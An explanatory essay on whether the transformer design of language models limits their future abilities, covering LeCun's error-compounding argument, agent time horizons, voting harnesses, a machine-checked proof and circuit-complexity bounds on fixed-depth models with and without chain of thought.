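# Whether the architecture of language models predicts their future capabilities, and the case against inevitable progress

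## How language models are built, and what an argument from architecture claims

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Nearly all the well-known ones share a neural network design, the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Language models have improved greatly since then, and forecasters disagree about whether the design gives a reason to expect the improvement to stop. Some critics argue from the way a transformer works that it will never have certain abilities. Their opponents put more trust in measured trends, which they extrapolate without a theory of why the curves have their shape. Judging between them requires knowing roughly what happens inside such a model.

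### From a sentence to the next token

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses the unfinished sentence "The cat is on the" as an example. Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model then replaces each token with a vector (a long list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position.

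These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, lets each position in the text draw on the positions before it. For every position, the layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in each key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into shares. Attention lets the vector for the last "the" take in information from "cat" and "on". The second part, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately.

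After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "mat" may well have the highest. Ordinary code picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass, and the whole loop is called autoregressive generation.

A transformer uses the same number of layers for easy and hard questions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a recent transformer with 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. Its main network has 552 billion weights, which are the numbers set during training, and uses about 16 billion of them to produce each token. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) counts the arithmetic operations in a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Any 17-token prompt took 109,243,372,873 operations, whether it asked for an explanation of renewable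 energy or posed an algebra puzzle.

### What training and software add

The weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens, most from text-only material and the rest from documents with images.

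In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely. The model is now trained to score well rather than to match existing text. DeepSeek-AI built many of these tasks automatically, each with an environment to work in and a way to check the result.

A model can also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This gives it more computation, because each extra token requires another forward pass. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a setting for how much it reasons this way. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased the model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using roughly two and a half times as many tokens.

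Finally, there is the harness, the term the United Nations University (UNU) uses in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* for the software through which a model receives context, uses tools and maintains state. When DeepSeek-AI ran identical weights in eight harness configurations on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2%.

Of all this, only the layers, the attention mechanism and the output of probabilities belong to the architecture in the strict sense. Pretraining and reinforcement learning determine the weights that fill it. Chain of thought is a way of using the finished model, though developers now train for it, and the harness is ordinary code outside the network. Critics nonetheless draw on features from several of these levels:

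| Feature | Where it comes from | What critics infer |
|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token output | The way developers run the model | Mistakes pile up in long answers |
| Fixed depth per token | The architecture | Problems with many dependent steps stay out of reach |
| Training by text prediction | Pretraining | The model learns what people write and misses how the world works |
| Weights that do not change in use | The way developers deploy the model | The model cannot learn from experience |

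"Argument from architecture" is therefore a loose name, which matters because a developer can change the training method without changing the network. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explicitly attributes one planning failure to next-token training rather than to the transformer. The paper also distinguishes training, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, from generation, in which it predicts from its own earlier output. Critics tend to conflate the two.

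### The argument in three premises

Whichever feature a critic starts from, the reasoning has the same form:

- **Design:** language models have feature F.
- **Obstacle:** F prevents ability X, or makes X too costly.
- **Persistence:** future systems will keep F.

An argument from architecture concludes that future systems will lack some capability, or that the capability will stay too expensive to matter. Sikka and Sikka give a complete example. They say that a model performs about N²·d operations on an input of N tokens, where d is the length of its vectors. Some tasks need more steps than that. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, for example, takes about n³. They conclude that the model must fail on large enough cases of such tasks, and that agents that run on language models must fail too.

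The design premise is the easiest to check, because one can inspect the system. The figure of N²·d covers a single forward pass, which produces one token. An answer that follows a long chain of thought takes many passes, so the premise doesn't hold for the answer as a whole. Similarly, "it only learns to predict text" is a fair description of a model straight out of pretraining, but not of one that has also gone through reinforcement learning.

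A single working counterexample refutes an obstacle premise of the form "F *prevents* X". For instance, some critics hold that neural networks only interpolate, meaning that they blend patterns from their training data and can never go beyond them. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a test on which any method that only interpolates must score exactly 0%. A standard two-layer transformer scored up to 100%. This refutes the claim about the architecture but, as the paper points out, leaves open whether any particular language model goes beyond interpolation.

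Arguments from architecture often leave out the obstacle premise. Millière and Buckner call this the "Redescription Fallacy". A critic describes the system as mere statistics or next-token prediction, then treats that description as proof that it lacks some higher ability. By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers that strike strings. Millière and Buckner add that knowing a trained model's architecture, training objective, size and data is often not enough to tell what it can do, so researchers have to run experiments on its behaviour and inner workings. *Against LLM Reductionism* notes that models gained qualitatively new abilities as they grew, while the architecture and training process stayed essentially the same. If an early model had feature F but lacked ability X, and a later model has both, then F was not what prevented X.

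*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* collects reasons to doubt that larger networks will be enough. One commenter on the post suggested another check, which is to ask of each argument whether it would also show that humans are not generally intelligent. Human brains are finite, they forget, and they learn from rewards that have little to do with science. The post's author replied that a brain is not a blank network trained by gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights), so the two may well differ. That is possible, but the argument then depends on the difference, and the critic still has to say what it is.

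The persistence premise usually gets the least support. Sikka and Sikka offer an intuition that reasoning models do not escape the limit they describe, and leave the rigorous analysis for later. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) likewise states that reasoning models "likely face similar constraints" and leaves the test to future work. A successful system without F would refute the premise, as would one that keeps F in the network and makes up for it elsewhere. Sikka and Sikka partly concede the second possibility when they accept that several language models together can do more than one alone.

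Some features of model designs change faster than others. In October 2025, Fichtl and colleagues knew of no model in the top ten of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, that used a mechanism requiring less computation than full attention, either in place of full attention or alongside it. By May 2026, models that mix full attention with such mechanisms had reached the top five of the leaderboard's web development ranking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes a model that keeps the transformer but adopts two compressed kinds of attention. Yet Fichtl and colleagues also conclude that the alternatives to full attention mostly share the transformer's theoretical limits and have some of their own. These changes therefore weaken an argument whose F is the computation attention requires, but not one whose F is fixed depth.

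Even a sound argument about language models would not apply to AI in general. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses the time since past breakthroughs to estimate the wait for the next, and arrives at a 25% chance of an advance as big as language models within three years. The method is crude, but anyone who forecasts a ceiling for AI as a whole needs some estimate of how likely such an advance is, and the design of the transformer cannot provide one.

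### Three kinds of limit

The word "cannot" in the obstacle premise covers at least three situations, and they differ in how long they are likely to last.

One kind of argument from architecture claims that the model cannot compute the answer, whatever its weights. Suppose someone shuffles five cups over and over and asks for their final order. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the right answer in a single forward pass for sequences of every length. More training data would not help, but a chain of thought might, because it gives the model more steps.

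In another, *training does not find the solution*, although suitable weights exist. The classic example is parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on 65,536 examples with eight bits each. Only 256 such strings exist, so a lookup table would have been enough, but accuracy on the training examples themselves stayed between 49.7% and 59.1%, close to guessing. The researchers attribute the failure to the training process rather than to what the network can represent. Better training methods can overcome limits of this sort. The same small transformers failed to learn whether a given link exists in a network of points until the researchers gave them feedback on every link instead of only on the final answer.

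The remaining possibility is that the architecture requires too much computation. Standard attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Engineers have since reduced this growth. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, lengthening the context 256-fold, from four thousand tokens to about a million, adds only a quarter to the computation for each new token. The growth in standard attention is therefore no longer a good reason to expect very long documents to stay impractical.

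An argument from architecture can show that a model will never do something only if it establishes a limit on what the model can compute, and even then the conclusion applies only to the system that the proof describes. Altabaa and colleagues took seven mathematical theories of transformers, worked out which of 19 tasks each theory classes as easy or hard, and compared these predictions with experiments. The "hard" predictions were right much more often than the "easy" ones, because an "easy" prediction tends to rest on a hand-built solution that training may never find. This supports the critics, but no theory fitted all the results. On pretrained language models with reasoning switched off, the best theory matched 12 of 17 outcomes, and two matched only 4. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the task settings up to the largest size tested. Many of the "hard" predictions were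 correct about one forward pass but did not reliably predict what the product people use can do.

### Strong and weak scepticism

Sceptics about further progress also defend two conclusions, one strong and one weak. The strong conclusion is that some important ability will stay out of reach however much data, money and ingenuity developers spend on systems of this design. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, comes close to this when he says, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (quoted in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer). The word "just" makes his claim weaker than the strong conclusion, because a developer who adds a new training method is no longer just scaling. The weak conclusion is that continued gains are not certain.

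*My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) rejects the strong form and accepts the weak one. Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher, wrote the essay a week before joining the AI company Anthropic. It considers the familiar comparison of language models to taller towers and better balloons, which bring you closer to the moon but will never get you there. Physical laws explain why towers and balloons fail, but Carlini knows of no such law for language models. He knows only of limits that people predicted, several of which the models had already partly passed by March 2025. Yet the essay also treats a five-year plateau as a real possibility. Training data, computing power or funding could run out, and each new trick could be harder to find than the last. Carlini's example is the American space programme, which stopped landing people on the moon even though no physical law prevented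 it from continuing. Its share of the federal budget had grown tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and then fell by half within five.

The two conclusions need very different amounts of evidence. To establish a ceiling, a sceptic needs the design, obstacle and persistence premises to all hold for the same ability, so doubt about any one of them lowers confidence in the conclusion. If each premise has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, there is a 51% chance that all three hold. The weak conclusion requires only that one of several things might go wrong. If continued progress depends on five independent conditions, each with a 95% chance of holding, there is a 23% chance that at least one fails. These numbers are only illustrations, and the asymmetry does not depend on them. The weak conclusion also requires no premise about transformers. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist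 perspective* separates theoretical reasons to expect a plateau, such as the belief that language models are not built right for the job, from empirical ones, such as a coming shortage of data or computing power. A shortage of data would slow progress even if the architecture had no flaw.

The weak form refutes the claim that progress is inevitable, but a forecaster who puts the chance of continued gains at 80% already accepts it. To disagree with that forecaster, a sceptic has to offer a lower probability and a reason for it. Carlini leaves open who bears the burden of proof once a trend has held across six orders of magnitude, and asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to name in advance the specific achievement that would change their minds.

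## Errors that accumulate one token at a time

Yann LeCun's best-known argument from architecture starts from autoregressive generation, in which a model's own output becomes part of its next input. LeCun supposes that each new token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is correct only if none of them does so. The chance that the first token stays inside the set is 1 − e, the chance that the first two both do is (1 − e)², and so on, which gives

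P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

However small e is, this probability approaches zero as n grows. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has less than a 0.01% chance. The chance of a correct answer halves roughly every 693 tokens.

LeCun used a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" in a debate at New York University in March 2023. At a seminar there in September 2025, he still called such models "doomed", as the trade news site PPC Land reported, and described the decay as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". That claim is the argument's persistence premise, and it is the easiest part to test because developers have had several years to try smaller changes.

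### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that errors are independent, equally likely at every token, and impossible to repair. LeCun mentions only the first of these assumptions on his slide.

Whether errors are independent matters because they can cluster. Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong from start to finish and the other 999 have no errors. One token in a thousand is still wrong, but 99.9% of answers are correct, whatever their length.

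If the risk of error varies from token to token, the result hardly changes as long as the average stays the same. It matters more whether the risk rises or falls as the answer gets longer. If the risk starts at one in a thousand per token and halves after every 1,000 tokens, the chance of a correct answer never drops below about 13%. If the risk rises, the formula overestimates that chance.

The assumption about repair is the weakest of the three. Suppose the model repairs 99% of its errors. Only one token in 100,000 then causes a lasting error, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about 90% of the time. But the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially with length, and falls to 37% at 100,000 tokens. Repairing a fixed share of errors therefore allows much longer answers, but doesn't remove the limit on their length.

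In that calculation, a system never recovers from an error that escapes the check. Miranda suggests a different model, in which a system moves between being on track and off track and always has some chance of getting back. If it goes off track with probability 0.001 at each step and recovers with probability 0.1, the chance of being on track settles at about 99%, however long the run is. Miranda proposes to test which model fits real systems better, especially those with a program that checks their work.

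The definition of e is also ambiguous. "Outside the set of correct answers" could mean that no continuation can lead to a correct answer. On that reading, errors are irreversible by definition, but e is no longer the rate at which a model makes visible mistakes. A wrong sum in a chain of thought that the model corrects two lines later would not count as an error, because a correct answer was still possible. Estimating e by counting ordinary mistakes and then treating each one as fatal therefore uses two different meanings of e.

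### How models fail at long, simple tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models can carry out a plan they do not have to devise. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Five of the seven models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

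The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more new errors when more of these earlier answers were wrong. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100, but even their accuracy fell when the history contained errors. One plausible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same manner, and a text full of mistakes usually continues with more of them.

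This contradicts the independence assumption and seems to support LeCun's argument, because it makes recovery harder. But it does not lower the chance of a run with no errors, which depends only on how the model behaves before its first error. The effect also disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which involves a new architecture: the training rewards success instead of likely continuations, and the models no longer see their earlier reasoning.

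The researchers then put many words into a single turn and measured how many a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models like DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six. With a chain of thought, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 steps and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

Sinha and colleagues also use LeCun's formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it increases the length a model can manage half the time from 69 steps to 693. The exponential that makes long answers fragile therefore also makes small improvements in accuracy very valuable.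 Their task is only adding up numbers, though, and the researchers call progress on it necessary but not sufficient for real work.

LeCun's formula does not fit well even on tasks of this kind. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks included reversing lists, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. A curve of the form (1 − r)ⁿ matched the results poorly, and the researchers' analysis suggests that the errors are correlated. In their model, small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism add up over the text, and the output goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold.

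Their formula has two parameters: r, which reflects the noise per token, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²))

where c is the length of the task. Accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks, then drops steeply, and eventually declines more slowly than an exponential. For very long tasks, doubling the length divides the accuracy by four. A model with 1% accuracy would fall to 0.25%, whereas LeCun's formula would take it to 0.01%.

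This hardly helps anyone who needs a long answer to be right, since accuracy still goes to zero. The diagnosis of the errors is more useful than the accuracy curve. When the researchers told the models to rewrite numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths. It worked again once the prompt prescribed a single method.

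Raju and Netrapalli also point out that picking a definite token at each step corrects errors. A slightly wrong vector usually still lies closest to the right token, and choosing that token discards the inaccuracy. LeCun blames this step for the accumulation of errors, but it also removes some of them.

### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, using relatively small models that do not write a long chain of thought. The shortest solution for D disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. Leading models had solved the puzzle reliably with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

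Their system splits the work into single moves. Each model call receives only the information needed for one move, so no model works from a long history that might contain errors. The software asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It also discards answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong has often made other mistakes.

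If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the correct move wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Without voting, a model that gets 99% of moves right has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of three votes for each move raises that chance to about 36%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Voting can therefore reduce the rate of uncorrected errors per move as the task gets longer, whereas a check that catches a fixed 99% of errors leaves that rate unchanged.

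The level at which voting happens matters. Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting over complete answers to their addition task and gained very little, presumably because most long answers contained an error.

A few lines of ordinary code solve the Tower of Hanoi, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it to test execution, and the result refutes the claim that a process made of token-by-token predictions must break down after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. The result is much weaker evidence about work that nobody knows how to divide into steps. The researchers defined the steps in advance, and the software could compare answers because identical moves look the same. Voting also fails if a model's most common answer is wrong, since repetition then adds votes for the same mistake. The harness handled the steps and the voting, and the models' weights and architecture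 stayed the same, so the method hardly seems like the "major redesign" that LeCun considers necessary.

### A half-life for AI agents

The same idea appears in a debate about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates agents' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which an agent's success rate falls to a given level. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation of these estimates, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need. Its success rate would then decay exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50% time horizon as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour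 tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

Under this model, the 80% time horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. Ord compared this prediction with the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the prediction, given the noise. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), already pointed to a larger gap than predicted, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Later AI models have moved further from the prediction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both horizons for that model, and METR published the figures for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

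| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the half-life model held | 80% horizon as measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |

These estimates are uncertain because METR has few long tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Even a 20% reduction would raise the ratio for Opus 4.6 only to about 0.09, well below 0.32.

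Agents thus fail short tasks more often than the half-life model predicts from their 50% horizons, and long tasks less often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The half-life model would predict about 21% for the longer tasks, because doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

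Ord changed his mind in February 2026. His paper *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts a new analysis that fits the data with a more flexible curve. The curve has an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 if the risk of failure per minute is constant and is below 1 if the risk falls as the task goes on. k was around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of about 0.15 between the two horizons, which is closer to the recent figures but still too high. Ord also warns that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability, because curves that fit the data equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

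But this falling curve does not prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because differences in difficulty between tasks can also produce one. If half of all tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, success is about 47% on one-hour tasks and about 44% on two-hour tasks, although the risk within each task never changes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual time-horizon curves cannot rule out a constant or even rising risk.

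Repeated attempts at the same task can help test whether the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. If the risk is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, even when some tasks are harder than others. Using METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, repeated successes were too common for a constant or falling risk, which would suggest that the risk rises. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people. Zhao also suggests that tasks may get harder faster than the time humans need for them increases. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* (named after a method for rating competitors) similarly treats the length of a task as a measure of its difficulty, and explains the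 data about as well as the half-life model.

METR's results suggest that random slips during a task don't explain most failures. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts per task. If each attempt were a fair coin toss, all six would have the same result only about 3% of the time. An agent that fails a task all six times probably lacks something the task requires, and a lower rate of random slips would not help it much.

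### Seventeen million lines, each one checked

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. On November 21, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted all of it.

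This is the clearest example of how little LeCun's formula restricts a system that can find its mistakes. Even if each line were a single token, an error rate of one in a thousand would give a chance of success with more than 7,000 zeros after the decimal point. To have an even chance of writing that many lines without a mistake, a model would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines.

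With a checker, a model does not have to be that accurate. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. If only the finished proof is checked, the model needs about a million complete attempts on average. If Lean checks each step as it comes, the model needs about 40 attempts at single steps. The number of attempts then grows in proportion to the length of the proof instead of exponentially. One can argue about whether a model with a proof checker is still a pure language model, but the model still writes its output one token at a time. Lean can reject a step that does not follow, but Alpöge and Claude had to find the steps that led to a proof.

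Most work has no such checker. A programmer's tests catch some errors and miss others. The flaws in a lawyer's brief or a research plan may appear only months later, if at all. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the agents' work can look finished yet contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. METR also found that agents do much worse when it judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it. LeCun's argument still describes a real danger for long tasks in which errors go unnoticed and later steps build on them.

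Error accumulation explains less about judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, a November 2026 report by Newsroom America, describes two of METR's newer tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. A score is a few tokens long, so errors have almost no room to accumulate in the answer itself. The models' poor scoring could come from a faulty chain of thought, but it could equally come from training, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply when nobody can quickly tell good answers from bad ones. In that case, a model that produced its whole answer at once would have the same problem.

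## A fixed number of layers and problems that need many steps

LeCun's formula depends on how often models make mistakes, which better training can change. Critics have another argument, which rests on a theorem. A model has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of operations that build on one another, however many it performs in parallel. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out the mathematical consequences in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022).

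### Five cups and a shallow circuit

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them, then another two, and so on. An observer can find where every cup ends up by remembering the current order and updating it after each swap. This takes as many steps as there are swaps, and each step has to wait for the one before. A team could finish sooner by dividing up the swaps. In the first round, one member works out the joint effect of swaps 1 and 2, another that of swaps 3 and 4, and so on. In each later round, they combine the results in pairs, until only one remains. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round, but the number of rounds still grows without limit as the number of swaps increases.

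Complexity theorists study such methods as circuits, which are networks of simple gates arranged in layers. In the class NC¹, each gate reads two inputs and the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, much as the team's rounds do. In the class TC⁰, the number of layers is the same for inputs of every length, but each gate can read any number of inputs and test whether enough of them are on. Counting and adding therefore take only a few layers.

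Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a TC⁰ circuit can do everything a transformer does in one forward pass, provided that the transformer's numbers have about log n bits for a text of n tokens. Roughly, this is because a transformer has a fixed number of attention layers, and each one adds up contributions from the whole text, which a TC⁰ circuit can do in a few layers. David Barrington showed in 1989 that tracking the order of five items through a series of swaps is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If one transformer could do this in a single forward pass for any number of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, and most theorists believe they are different.

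The argument does not work with four cups because the rearrangements of four items, unlike those of five, break down into simpler operations that a shallow circuit can handle. Problems in which the order of events makes no difference are easier still. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives the example of adding numbers modulo 60, which a shallow circuit does correctly on every input. Even with five cups, a shallow circuit can narrow down the final order by counting the swaps. An even number of swaps leaves the cups in one of 60 orders and an odd number in one of the other 60, so a guess has a 1 in 60 chance of being right instead of 1 in 120.

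### An assumption that is still unproved

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026), both from November, still treat the separation as a conjecture. Proofs that circuits cannot do something are extremely hard to find. In the same month, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) noted that no one had shown that any problem in the large class NP requires general circuits with more gates than some fixed multiple of the input's length. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, an OpenAI preprint of November 24 on matrix multiplication may contain the first such proof, but independent specialists still have to verify it. The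 proof concerns spotting duplicates in a list, and its bound of n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive a, is only slightly above n. Even if the proof holds, it does not settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

Results from the autumn of 2026 also gave reason to put a little less trust in conjectures that theorists believe but haven't proved. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how an Anthropic model found faster algorithms for two classic problems, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths, which refuted assumptions that theorists had relied on for decades. Later that month, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another standard assumption about how hard certain problems are. None of these results bears directly on TC⁰ and NC¹.

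Critics don't need the conjecture if they assume that a model's numbers have a fixed number of bits, however long the text is. This assumption is closer to how real models run. Petty and colleagues review proofs that such a transformer can at best solve tasks in which new values overwrite old ones, and possibly only tasks in which a value never changes once set. It cannot track even two cups that sometimes swap places if it has to be right for every number of swaps. The limit on a single forward pass is therefore fairly secure, even if the conjecture is false.

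### How much the limit restricts real models

The theorem is about a transformer that must be right on every input of every length. *Ceiling of a Task* describes a version of the problem in which nearly all inputs contain very few real rearrangements. If the conjecture holds, no shallow circuit solves every input, but a shallow circuit can still solve almost all the inputs that come up.

The requirement that one model handle every length matters even more. A transformer needs more layers to follow longer sequences, but the number has to grow only with the logarithm of the length, which Merrill and Sabharwal have shown is enough. If each of the team's rounds takes two layers, a 40-layer model like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could fit in 20 rounds, enough for about a million swaps. These numbers are only an illustration, but a fixed number of layers could in principle be enough for very long problems.

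Real models fall far short of this. Lee gave Qwen3.8-27B sequences of rearrangements of five items and asked for the resulting order without any visible reasoning. With two rearrangements, the model was right in 3 of 100 cases. It typically gave the last rearrangement as its answer. A model of this size has far more layers than two steps require, so the theorem can't explain the failure. Lee likewise warns that a bound on arbitrarily long inputs does not establish why a model fails on short ones.

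Experiments with small transformers are ambiguous in the same way. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a small transformer that its developers trained specifically on this task, with sequences of up to 16 rearrangements and the correct order supplied at every position. Even with eight times the normal amount of training, it solved only sequences of up to six rearrangements and performed at chance from twelve onwards. A model of the same depth solved every length in the training range when the developers fed information from its later layers back into its next step. This fits the theory well, because the improvement came from extra sequential steps. But the theory doesn't set a limit at any particular length, and a deeper network or better training might have raised the length at which the model failed.

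### Writing down the order of the cups

A chain of thought removes the obstacle. After each swap, the model writes down the new order, and the next forward passes only have to find that order in the text and apply one more swap. Each pass is still shallow, but it can use what earlier passes wrote, so the model can carry out more dependent steps by writing more tokens.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal examined how much this adds, and others have since extended their results. In the table, n is the length of the input. The results for chains of up to polynomial length assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the chain, as in the definitions of *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026).

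| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can compute | Can it follow five cups? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Not for every number of swaps, unless TC⁰ = NC¹ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, a class fairly close to TC⁰ | Not for every number of swaps, unless TC⁰ = NC¹ |
| About n | All regular languages, and nothing beyond the context-sensitive ones | Yes |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Yes |
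| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute | Yes |

L contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. A chain of logarithmic length helps so little because, with a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible chains grows only polynomially. A shallow circuit can therefore check all of them at once and keep the one that the model would have written.

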